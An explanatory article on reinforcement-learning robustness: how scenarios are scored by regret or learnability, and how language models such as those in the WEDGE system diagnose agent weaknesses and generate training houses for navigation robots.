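# Using language models to generate scenarios that expose and correct failures of reinforcement-learning agents

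## Why trained agents fail in unfamiliar situations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. It has produced agents that play board games and video games better than any human, and engineers apply it to robots, cars and energy systems. These agents often do very well in the situations they trained on but badly in others, even some that look only slightly different. One recent approach to this problem uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can write prose and computer code. The language model reads a record of what the agent did, proposes an explanation for its failures, and writes new simulated situations that test the explanation or give the agent practice.

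### A robot looking for a mug

Suppose a robot has to find a mug in a simulated house. The house is the environment, which has starting states, rules for what follows each action, and rewards. At every step the robot receives an observation, here a camera image, and picks an action such as moving forward or turning left. The policy is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The robot sees only what is in front of its camera, so it must act on partial information. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is the normal condition in real applications.

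The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action, say 1 when the robot reaches the mug and 0 otherwise. The return adds up the rewards of a whole attempt, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training adjusts the policy over many attempts to raise its expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, reaching the mug at step 10 gives a return of about 0.90, and reaching it at step 100 gives about 0.37, so training favours short routes. A rollout is one attempt from start to finish, and the success rate is the share of rollouts in which the policy completes the task.

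The rooms, the doors, the robot's starting point and the mug's location can all still vary. One particular choice of them is a scenario, which many papers call a level. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, calls such environments underspecified because they have free parameters, such as the placement of walls, that must be fixed before the agent has a concrete world to act in. The target environment is the mix of scenarios in which the designers ultimately want the robot to work, perhaps real homes.

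### What a high average hides

Ordinary training draws scenarios from a fixed mix and raises the average return across them, and ordinary testing also reports an average. Suppose an agent must find a mug that is on the kitchen counter in 99 of every 100 training houses and on a bedroom shelf in the other. A policy that always heads for the kitchen can succeed 99% of the time, and only one house in a hundred provides evidence against it. The mug on the bedroom shelf is an edge case, a situation that is rare in the target environment and that the policy may handle badly.

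*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal when too few training scenarios distinguish that goal from the intended one. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, training stops once the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a fraction α of training scenarios. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each of those scenarios and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop with this policy.

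The theorem shows only that this can happen, so the same researchers also trained agents in small mazes to see whether it does. In one maze, a mouse earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which was usually in the top left corner. Agents trained on a fixed random mix of scenarios learned to go to the corner. In that maze and in one with keys and chests, the error persisted until about 10% of the training scenarios distinguished the two goals. In a third maze, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough. This failure is known as goal misgeneralization. The agent still navigates the maze well but pursues the wrong goal, and its score in common scenarios doesn't reveal the error.

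Agents can also reach the right goal by means that work only in familiar conditions. The best-known case is the video game Pong, in which the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball. The opponent's position therefore predicts the height of the ball, and agents learn to rely on it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that inspection misses this shortcut because tools that highlight the parts of the image that matter to the network pick out the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible. Only a change in the game exposes the shortcut. In one of their variants, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which makes the game no harder for a person.

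The researchers built more than 200 such variants of Atari games, most of them simplifications, and compared agents with about 130 people who had practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes. People scored much higher in the variant on 11 of 15 games. The scores of IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from the screen, fell by more than half on 10 of the 15. Added difficulty may explain some of the drops, since people also did worse when the maze in Ms. Pac-Man changed, and the variant of Bank Heist added police cars that never stop chasing the player. But it cannot explain most of them, whereas it could have explained the drops in earlier studies that had made the games harder.

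These failures are difficult to notice in time because they are rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training rollouts, it fell about once in every 110,000 rollouts. A test of 10,000 random rollouts would have had roughly a nine in ten chance of showing no falls.

### Testing a policy and training it further

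An adversarial scenario is one chosen because the current policy does badly in it. Testers use these scenarios to find out where and how often a fixed policy fails, while trainers let the policy learn from them so that it improves.

Testers and trainers need different scenarios. A house in which the robot never finds the mug is valuable to a tester if it is solvable, meaning that at least one possible policy would succeed there. The same house may be useless to a trainer, because an agent that never succeeds never receives the reward it is supposed to learn from. Trainers therefore often prefer scenarios of medium difficulty, which is the idea behind the measure called learnability. Such scenarios may be poor evidence about safety if real homes rarely resemble them.

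Training an agent on situations that expose a failure does not necessarily correct it, as the game of Go shows. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, and won more than 97% of games. The opponents did not play Go well but won by leading KataGo into blunders, which conclusively demonstrated a weakness. KataGo's developers then began some of its training games from positions typical of the attack, and the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Repeating the old test would therefore have wrongly suggested that the weakness was cured.

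Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, instead gave the attacker more training against the improved program. It won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy, using 8% as much computing as the defence. After nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, a newly trained attacker with under 5% of the defender's computing budget still won 81% of games at one setting of the defender's search. An agent's success in scenarios it has trained on is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in scenarios nobody has found yet. Go may be a harsh comparison, because a Go opponent actively looks for weaknesses and a household robot faces no such opponent. A robot's policy can still work better than before in most homes, even if its worst case is very bad.

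If a policy improves after practice on scenarios aimed at a suspected weakness, that doesn't prove it had the weakness. Extra practice on any varied set of houses might have helped as much.

### Methods before language models

The oldest remedy is to vary the simulator at random. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that if a simulator varies enough, the real world will look to the model like one more variation. They randomized the textures, lighting, camera position, stray objects on the table and image noise, without trying to make the scenes realistic. They trained an object detector, not a policy, and it located objects on a real table to within about 1.5 cm after training only on simulated images. Others applied this method, called domain randomization, to policies. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in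 *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated it by widening the range of simulator settings as the policy improved, and a robot hand trained entirely in simulation was then able to manipulate a real cube. As in the mouse's maze, if the scenarios that would reveal a failure are rare, random variation seldom produces them.

Safety engineers test the finished system as a black box, searching a simulator for disturbances that make it fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A cost function, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, usually guides the search from near misses towards collisions. Where failures were too rare to provide this guidance, Uesato and colleagues learned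 from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. Their method found a fall by the humanoid, while random testing needed about 3,100 times as many rollouts to find one.

A search of this kind tends to settle on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). To address this in simulated football, Samvelyan divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and collected hard situations for each cell separately. In some of these situations, a leading team of agents shot into its own goal.

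A third line of work trained the source of difficulty as well as the agent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second agent to push a simulated robot at chosen points, such as its feet, and rewarded this adversary whenever the robot did badly. The two took turns learning, because a robot that faces a fixed adversary can get used to it. The adversary's force also needs a limit, because a strong enough push makes the task impossible and leaves the robot nothing to learn. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reviews evidence that training with this method can become unstable or fail to converge even in very simple control problems.

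Unsupervised environment design extended the idea from pushes to whole scenarios. It chooses or generates these automatically, based on the agent's performance. Many of its methods rank scenarios by regret, the difference between the best return any policy could get in that scenario and the return the current policy gets.

### What a language model adds

All of these methods search a space that someone defined in advance. A random sampler can move the mug only if a programmer made its position adjustable, and it doesn't favour a half-open door or a mug behind a toaster over a new colour for the skirting board. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about kitchens, doors and things going wrong, so it can suggest putting the mug behind a toaster without anyone specifying that possibility. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues,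 2024) lists generalization to unseen environments among the long-standing problems of reinforcement learning, and describes this prior knowledge and the ability to reason in steps as the main things language models bring to it.

Language models can also guess the cause of a failure from its record and state that guess in a form that a computer can check. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that search simulated homes for household objects. A language model receives 15 successful and 15 failed rollouts, each described by measurements such as the number of rooms and the length of the shortest route. It returns a possible weakness, a short reason for it, and a few lines of Python that compute a related quantity for any scenario. One such quantity is the share of the route that the robot must travel before the target first comes into view.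 Another agent on the same task may have no trouble travelling a long way before it sees the target and fail mainly when the object is hard to see, so a house that is good practice for one agent can be of little use to the other.

Because a language model can write code, it can act as the generator, the part of the system that proposes new scenarios. Depending on the method, it fills in the settings of an existing simulator or writes the program for a new one. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the language model only names the agent's weakness, and ordinary procedures then move the object, change the starting point or build a new floor plan.

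The language model's guesses can still be wrong, so the full process tests them with measurements. First, the policy runs through a set of scenarios, and each scenario receives a score for how badly the policy does there or how much it might learn. The language model then compares successes with failures and guesses what causes the failures, and this guess must also fit the wider record of runs. Next, the model writes new scenarios that contain the suspected difficulty in varying degrees. A check removes the broken ones, such as a house in which no path leads to the mug, and further rollouts measure how hard the rest are for the current policy. The policy trains on the scenarios that pass. Finally, it is tested on scenarios kept out of the whole procedure, preferably ones from the target environment, to see whether it has improved.

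The new results can then inform the next diagnosis in a closed loop. Repeating the diagnosis matters because training changes the policy and its weaknesses. When the aim is only to test the policy, the training step is left out.

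## Scoring a scenario by failure, regret or learnability

A generator can propose far more scenarios than a policy can train on, so most methods score the scenarios and keep the highest-scoring ones. Researchers have proposed regret and learnability as scores because the obvious choice, how badly the policy performs, works poorly in training.

### Why the worst case rewards impossible scenarios

Let U(π, θ) stand for the expected return of policy π in scenario θ. Under the worst-case objective, training pushes the policy to maximise this number and the generator to minimise it:

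max over π of [ min over θ of U(π, θ) ]

Pinto and colleagues' adversary, which pushed on a simulated robot's feet, followed this pattern. The objective is attractive for safety because its goal is the policy with the highest guaranteed performance.

But suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the mug and 0 otherwise, and the generator can put the mug in a sealed room. No return can fall below 0, so the generator can't do better than the sealed room, whatever the policy learns. The objective also can't distinguish an excellent policy from a useless one, since both have a worst-case return of 0.

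In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated hopping robot against an adversary that twisted its joints. They capped the adversary's force at a fraction of the robot's own strength and raised that fraction from 0.1 to 1 over the first 300 rounds of training. Once the adversary reached full strength, the robot's return fell to zero and stayed there. Testers who sort scenarios by failure rate have a related problem, because the impossible ones rank highest and testers learn nothing about the policy from them.

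### Regret and the game in PAIRED

Regret compares the policy with what was achievable in the same scenario:

regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here π* is the best policy for scenario θ. The sealed room has a regret of 0 because even the best policy earns nothing there. A house the robot has mastered also has regret near 0. Regret is high only where success is possible but the current policy fails. If the generator maximises regret and the policy minimises it, the ideal outcome is a minimax regret policy, whose largest regret over all scenarios is as small as possible.

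Dennis and colleagues proved that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that two conditions hold. Some policy must be able to do this, and returns must vary less among successes, and less among failures, than the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The earlier example with discounting violates the second condition. The robot earned 0.90 for reaching the mug quickly and 0.37 for reaching it slowly, a difference of 0.53, but the gap between slow success and failure is only 0.37. Being slow in an easy house can then produce more regret than failing in a hard one, and the guarantee no longer applies.

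In practice nobody knows the best policy for each scenario. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), instead compares the agent they want to train, the protagonist, with a second agent, the antagonist. A third network, the generator, builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then obstacles one at a time. Both agents run through the maze several times, and PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The generator and the antagonist receive this difference as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

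If the generator walls off the goal, both agents get zero reward and so does the generator, because it is rewarded only when the antagonist does better than the protagonist. When faster solutions earn more reward, the antagonist scores highest in easy mazes, so the generator gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the generator gets no more reward from it and has to move on to a harder one. This process creates a curriculum without anyone specifying what makes a maze difficult.

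The researchers tested the agents in mazes designed by people, which none of the agents had seen. In one maze, Labyrinth, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained on the worst-case objective and none for agents trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none.

The theory behind PAIRED assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour, but training may never reach one. The antagonist is also a poor substitute for the best policy when neither agent has learned a necessary skill. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to the mazes. If neither agent has learned to use the key, neither can get past the door. The estimated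 regret is then zero, so the generator is not rewarded for building such mazes, and neither agent learns to use the key.

### Prioritized Level Replay and its estimates of regret

Prioritized Level Replay draws scenarios at random instead of training a generator. At the start of each episode, it either samples a new scenario or replays a stored one, favouring those with high scores and those it hasn't used for a while. After the episode, it updates the scenario's score and keeps only the highest-scoring scenarios in storage. ACCEL, a later extension, also makes small random changes to high-scoring scenarios, such as adding a wall, and scores the results.

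Jiang, Dennis and colleagues showed in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the method comes closer to minimax regret if the policy learns only from replayed scenarios. New random scenarios are scored but not used for training. This discards training data, but it stops random scenarios from pulling the policy towards whatever works in a typical scenario and weakening its performance in the worst case. Policies trained with the modified method, Robust PLR, transferred better to unfamiliar mazes and racetracks than those trained with the original.

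Replay still needs an estimate of regret, and the two usual ones rely on the agent's value function. This is a network, trained alongside the policy, that predicts the return still to come from the current observation. Write V(oₜ) for its prediction at step t. Each step brings a surprise,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)

which is positive when events turn out better than the network predicted. The positive value loss of a run of T steps averages the good surprises and sets the bad ones to zero:

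positive value loss = (1/T) Σₜ max(δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, 0)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later surprises count. Maximum Monte Carlo instead compares the predictions with the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in the scenario, R_max:

maximum Monte Carlo = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

Positive value loss measures how far the policy exceeded expectations, whereas regret measures how far it fell short of the best possible return. Maximum Monte Carlo is closer to the definition of regret, but R_max is a poor guide to the best possible return until the agent has had at least one very good run, which it may not have had in the scenarios that matter most.

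### What the estimates actually track

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both estimates in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates around obstacles using laser range readings. They took the best agent trained with maximum Monte Carlo and collected 2,500 scenarios, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo correlated slightly with the success rate and not at all with how much the agent could still learn. Positive value loss correlated weakly with how much the agent could learn, but its scores varied so much that scenarios the agent had already mastered often ranked near the top. The agent therefore spent much of its training on scenarios it could already solve.

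Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is at fault, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its return well. Suppose every house looks the same from the doorway and the network always predicts 0.5. The best return on record is 1 both in a house that the robot always solves and in one that it solves half the time, so Maximum Monte Carlo gives both a score of 0.5. A house that the robot has never solved gets −0.5. The score therefore shows whether the robot has ever solved a house, but not how reliably it does so.

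This is evidence against the estimates, not against regret itself. The researchers also trained agents with a score close to true regret, which they computed by sampling only solvable scenarios and ranking them by failure rate. Those agents did very well, but the same ranking did poorly when the sample included impossible scenarios.

### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative needs no estimate of the best policy. If the policy succeeds in a scenario with probability p, then

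learnability = p(1 − p)

Learnability is the product p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a run produces a success to learn from and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. It is 0 when the policy always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. It also equals the variance of a single success-or-failure outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the policy is. Tzannetos and colleagues had earlier proved, for two simple learning settings, that choosing the task with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

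Sampling for Learnability draws several thousand random scenarios, runs the current policy in each, and keeps the thousand or so with the highest p(1 − p). The policy then trains on a mixture of these and fresh random scenarios for a while before the selection starts again. DiCode, a system in which a language model writes scenarios as code, also uses learnability.

To compare methods, the researchers sampled 10,000 solvable scenarios, ran each agent ten times in every one, and selected the small percentage in which that agent did worst. They then ran the agent again on these scenarios, because some of the worst results would have been due to bad luck. In single-robot navigation, all methods had similar average success, but agents trained on scenarios chosen for learnability did clearly better in their worst scenarios. These agents also did best in the worst scenarios of a standard maze benchmark,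 although most methods had performed similarly on the usual hand-designed tests.

The method needs extra rollouts, which take little time in a simulator that runs thousands of copies in parallel but a long time in a slow one. Using fewer rollouts risks missing rare successes. If the policy solves a scenario 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten rollouts will include no success, and the scenario's measured learnability will then be zero.

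### Four scenarios compared

Suppose the robot faces four houses. The mug is in a sealed room in the first, in a closed cupboard in the second, on a cluttered table in the third and on an open counter in the fourth. The robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the mug and 0 otherwise, with no discount for time, so its expected return equals its success rate.

| Mug's location | Best possible success | Current success | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
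|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | 0 | 0 | **1.00** | 0 | 0 |
| Closed cupboard | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.09 |
| Cluttered table | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.25** |
| Open counter | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Scoring by failure rate selects the sealed room, where the robot has nothing to learn. Scoring by regret selects the closed cupboard, which is the most useful find for a tester. Scoring by learnability selects the cluttered table, where the robot would succeed in about 50 of 100 training runs and fail in about 50, so it could compare what worked with what didn't. With the closed cupboard, it would have only ten successes to learn from.

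None of the scores accounts for how common a house is. If nearly all real homes had the mug on an open counter and one in 10,000 had it in a closed cupboard, the counter would cause about 200 times as many failures in use as the cupboard. All three scores would still rank the cupboard above the counter.

### Where regret stalls and where chance misleads

Training can stall even when regret is measured perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that walks up a corridor to a fork. The goal is on the left in one scenario and on the right in another, and the agent can't tell which scenario it is in. The reward is 1 for choosing the correct side and −1 for choosing the wrong one. A policy given the goal's location would earn 1 in either scenario, while an agent that picks at random earns 0 on average, so its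 regret is 1 in both. No policy has a lower worst-case regret. Always turning left, for example, gives a regret of 0 when the goal is on the left and 2 when it is on the right.

If the generator can also produce ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, regret on those mazes can't exceed 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore keeps producing the two forks, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglects the mazes, where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. It arises because regret compares the agent with a policy made for one particular scenario, which in effect has the goal's location built in.

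One remedy is to play the regret game in stages. Once the first game settles, the method freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can occur in the scenarios chosen so far, removes those scenarios from the generator's options, and starts a new game on the rest. The policy keeps its worst-case guarantee while its regret elsewhere falls or stays the same. In experiments where some regret was impossible to remove, the agent kept learning after the standard method had stalled. Running enough stages to cover every scenario is infeasible, so someone has to decide when to stop.

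Scoring by learnability doesn't solve the fork problem, because the agent that picks at random succeeds half the time in each scenario, which gives both the highest possible score.

Chance in the environment itself causes a similar error. If a door jams at random in half of all runs, no policy can reach the mug more than half the time. An optimal policy has zero regret in this house, but the house's learnability stays at 0.25. Maximum Monte Carlo also wrongly estimates regret at about 0.5, because the best return on record is 1 and an accurate value function predicts about 0.5. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic environments that end in success or failure. For graded rewards, they suggest using the variance of the return over repeated runs, but a door that jams at random would also make that variance high.

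### Newer scores

Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to measure more directly what a scenario has to teach.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRACED* that positive value loss misses the part of regret that comes from misjudging what an action will do. They therefore train another network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and add its average error to the positive value loss. Scenarios where the network predicts the next state poorly then rank higher. A second term, co-learnability, favours scenarios where practice carries over to others. It measures how much the difficulty of other replayed scenarios drops after the agent trains on the scenario being scored.

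TRACED's agents succeeded in 66% of attempts at 12 unfamiliar mazes after 10,000 training updates, compared with 54% for ACCEL. With twice as many updates, ACCEL reached 60% and Robust PLR 65%, so TRACED's clearest gain is in speed. It trained for about 14 hours, compared with 32 for Robust PLR. Cho and colleagues didn't report TRACED at 20,000 updates because longer trial runs oscillated after converging, so it is unclear whether its lead would last. On six unfamiliar terrains for a simulated two-legged walker, TRACED's mean return was 90 out of a possible 300, and ACCEL's was 50. In the robot navigation task, TRACED only matched selection by learnability.

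Most of the improvement came from the prediction error. In a separate set of maze runs, the full method solved 70%, the version without co-learnability 65%, and the version without prediction error 40%. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the error becomes a noisy signal when the environment is highly random. Nobody can predict whether the jamming door will open, so a scenario containing it could keep a high score even when the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

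Li, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Marginal Benefit Driven RL Teacher for Unsupervised Environment Design*, score a scenario by how much training on it improves the agent's return there, compared with a copy saved before the training. They call this score marginal benefit, and regard regret as only an upper limit on what an agent could gain. In a simulated lunar lander, agents tended to improve more in scenarios with higher regret, but the results were widely scattered and many high-regret scenarios produced little progress.

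An impossible scenario has no marginal benefit, and the jamming door has none on average. The score is noisy, however. With ten runs before training and ten after, luck alone typically shifts the measured success rate of a half-solved scenario by about 0.2, which can easily hide a real gain of a few points. The score also measures progress in the same scenario the agent trained on, so memorising one house would count as improvement. Generators trained on this score tended to produce similar scenarios repeatedly, so Li and colleagues added a separate rule that admits a scenario to the stored collection only if it is different enough. They report the best results among methods that train a generator by reinforcement learning.

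Mead and colleagues' score, Maximised Negative Advantage, is high when the agent reaches a promising position and then wastes it. At each point in a run, the method takes the value function's predictions of return over the following steps, including rewards already collected, and subtracts the last prediction from the highest. Suppose the value function predicts 0.9 when the robot has the mug in view, but only 0.2 after the robot turns the wrong way. The drop of 0.7 suggests that a better policy could have earned more from there. The method averages such drops over the run and over different time spans. Because an overoptimistic value function could give impossible scenarios high scores, the method sets the score to zero if the agent has never solved the scenario.

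Mead and colleagues compared scores in ordinary mazes, mazes with a key and a locked door, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto storage squares. The table gives the share of unfamiliar test levels that agents solved, averaged over eight training runs. The learnability row uses Rutherford and colleagues' method, and the rows for the three regret estimates use Prioritized Level Replay.

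| How training scenarios were chosen | Mazes | Mazes with key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Positive value loss | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Maximised Negative Advantage | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

In the mazes with a key, both older estimates did worse than random choice. Few random mazes force the agent to use the key, and a score that favours mazes the agent already solves steers it away from those few. Selecting mazes by Maximised Negative Advantage did find them. Learnability did better than random choice but much worse than Maximised Negative Advantage, perhaps because it depends only on whether a run succeeded.

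Part of this ranking reverses in Sokoban. With ACCEL instead of Prioritized Level Replay, agents solved 51% of the puzzles using maximum Monte Carlo and 21% using Maximised Negative Advantage. A single unreachable box makes a puzzle impossible, so most random puzzles have no solution and many of the others are very hard. Mead and colleagues suggest that a score that favours difficult scenarios is less useful when such scenarios are already common.

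Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for estimated regret in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* when solvable scenarios are scarce. They paired random instructions with random grid worlds, which often produced impossible tasks, such as opening a red door in a world with no doors. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while agents trained on pairs selected by estimated regret did far better. Favoring scenarios that the agent has already solved at least once is valuable when most proposals are impossible, although it is a handicap when most are easy.

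## Diagnosing what a policy is weak at

If the robot fails nine times out of ten when the mug is in a closed cupboard, the score alone doesn't show whether the cause is the cupboard door, the length of the route or the mug being out of sight. Anyone who wants to build more houses that expose the same weakness needs to know which of these to reproduce. A diagnosis is a claim that the policy succeeds less often as a particular quantity, such as the length of the route, increases. The quantity is defined so that a computer can measure it in any house.

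Zhang and colleagues built WEDGE (Weakness-guided Environment Design, Generation, and Evaluation), a system for robots that search for household objects, around claims of this kind.

### From thirty runs to a suspected weakness

WEDGE first freezes the policy, so that it stops learning, and runs it through a set of test houses from ProcTHOR, a program that generates furnished floor plans. For each run, WEDGE records whether the robot found its target and takes a fixed set of measurements. Some describe the house, such as its floor area and number of doors. Others describe the target (how much of its room has a clear view of it) or the shortest route to it (how many rooms the route crosses, how far the robot must go before the target comes into view). The rest describe the robot's behaviour, such as how often it went back over the same ground.

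A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compares 15 successful runs with 15 failed ones. The equal split matters because the best agent in the study succeeds in 82% of its runs, so 30 runs picked at random would include only about five failures. The prompt calls for exactly five new features, each written as a Python function that turns the measurements of one run into a single number. The functions may use measurements of the house, the target and the route, but not of the robot's behaviour. How much the robot turns on the spot, for example, might predict failure very well, but it can't be built into a new house.

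The language model may not learn much from the 30 runs. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) asked language models for patterns that separate two groups, such as truthful hotel reviews from the rest. GPT-4o's best pattern classified an average of 68.6% of new cases correctly across five tasks, both with 30 labelled examples in the prompt and with none. The model seems to have relied on prior knowledge of the subject. The result may not apply here, because GPT-4o is an old model and hotel reviews are a more familiar subject than one robot's failures. Zhang and colleagues don't report what Gemini proposes when given no runs. A guess from general knowledge does little harm, though, if the next stage tests it against this policy's record.

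### Four tests

WEDGE computes each proposed feature for every run in the diagnostic set, not only the 30 given to the language model, and drops the feature as soon as it fails one of four tests.

To pass the coverage test, a feature must have a value in at least 95% of runs, and that value must vary. The redundancy test compares the feature with those WEDGE has already accepted. WEDGE discards the feature if its rank correlation with any of them reaches 0.85, because it then adds too little. For example, the number of rooms on the route and the number of doors on it will often rise and fall together.

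The test of predictiveness matters most. WEDGE sorts the runs by the value of the feature f and compares the policy's success rate, SR, in the lowest third of runs, L, with its success rate in the highest third, H:

success gap = |SR(L) − SR(H)|

The gap must be at least 10 percentage points and statistically significant at the 5% level. To guard against flukes, WEDGE also sets the boundaries between the thirds using a random 70% of the runs and applies them to the other 30%, where the gap must have the same direction and be at least 5 points.

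The last test checks whether the new feature adds information beyond the features already accepted. WEDGE fits a logistic regression that predicts success from the accepted features, then fits it again with the new one included. It scores each fit by the probability that the model ranks a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The new feature must raise this probability by at least 0.01.

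When a feature fails, the language model receives a fresh sample of runs and tries again. The diagnosis takes about ten calls to the language model per agent. If each call yields five proposals, there are about 50 candidates, and two or three worthless ones could pass a 5% significance test by chance. The minimum gap and the held-out runs therefore matter more than the significance test.

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) used this pattern of proposing and then testing before WEDGE did. GPT-3 read a few samples from two collections of text and proposed ways they differ, and a statistical test on a larger part of each collection removed the proposals it didn't support. The test relied on a second language model to judge whether each proposal was true of each text. WEDGE's proposals are code, so they can be checked by running them instead.

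### How one feature works

WEDGE calls one of its features blind_path_ratio:

blind_path_ratio = distance before the target first comes into view / length of the shortest route

Suppose the mug is on a kitchen counter and comes into view 3 metres before the end of the route. If the robot starts in the hall, 5 metres away, it travels 2 metres without seeing the mug, so the ratio is 2/5 = 0.4. If it starts in the far bedroom, 15 metres away, it travels 12 metres without seeing the mug, so the ratio is 12/15 = 0.8.

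Suppose the diagnostic set contains 600 runs. The robot succeeds in 140 of the 200 runs with the lowest ratios (70%) and in 66 of the 200 with the highest (33%). The success gap is 37 points, which easily passes the test.

WEDGE then picks the accepted feature with the largest gap and finds the range of values in which the policy does worse than its own average. If that range begins at 0.6 in this example, it includes starting in the bedroom but not in the hall. To produce more cases in this range, WEDGE changes the target's position, the starting point or the floor plan, depending on the feature. Moving the mug around the kitchen changes how visible it is from inside the room, while a new starting point changes how much of the route is blind. WEDGE discards invalid cases, such as a mug in mid-air or a start with no path to the target, and generates new floor plans only when the existing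 ones supply too few cases.

A house can contain the weakness and still be far too easy or too hard, so the frozen policy attempts each candidate five times, and WEDGE keeps the houses where the policy succeeds two or three times. Learnability is close to its maximum at success rates of 40% and 60%, so this filter roughly selects for learnability. It is imprecise because five attempts give only a noisy estimate of the success rate. A house with a true success rate of 50% passes only about 62% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% still passes about a quarter of the time.

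### Three agents, three kinds of training

Zhang and colleagues applied WEDGE to three agents that do the same task but learn in different ways. They call the first DD-PPO, after the reinforcement-learning algorithm that trained it, and credit it to *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It had already trained in ProcTHOR houses, and it continued reinforcement learning for another 10 million steps on a mixture of those houses and the selected ones. The second, Uni-NaVid, is a language model that takes in video and a written instruction and learned to navigate by imitating recorded routes (*Uni-NaVid*, 2024). It adapted by imitating 2,480 of its own successful runs. The third, Gemini 3.8 Flash, is a general-purpose model whose weights Zhang and colleagues couldn't change, so they put one of its successful runs into its prompt as a worked example.

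DD-PPO struggled most when the target had low visibility from within its room, with a success gap of 28.5 points. Uni-NaVid and Gemini both struggled most with long blind routes, with gaps of 37.3 and 37.6 points.

Each agent also had two controls with the same number of houses, runs or worked examples. One control used random houses and the other used hard ones. For DD-PPO, the hard houses were those where it succeeded least often. For the other two agents, they were houses where the agent had failed once and then succeeded on another attempt. The table gives success rates in per cent in ProcTHOR and in HM3D, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings. In the second round, WEDGE diagnosed the improved agent again and gave it further practice.

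| Agent and test houses | Before | Random | Hard | WEDGE, round 1 | WEDGE, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO, ProcTHOR | 82.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Uni-NaVid, ProcTHOR | 51.6 | 46.6 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
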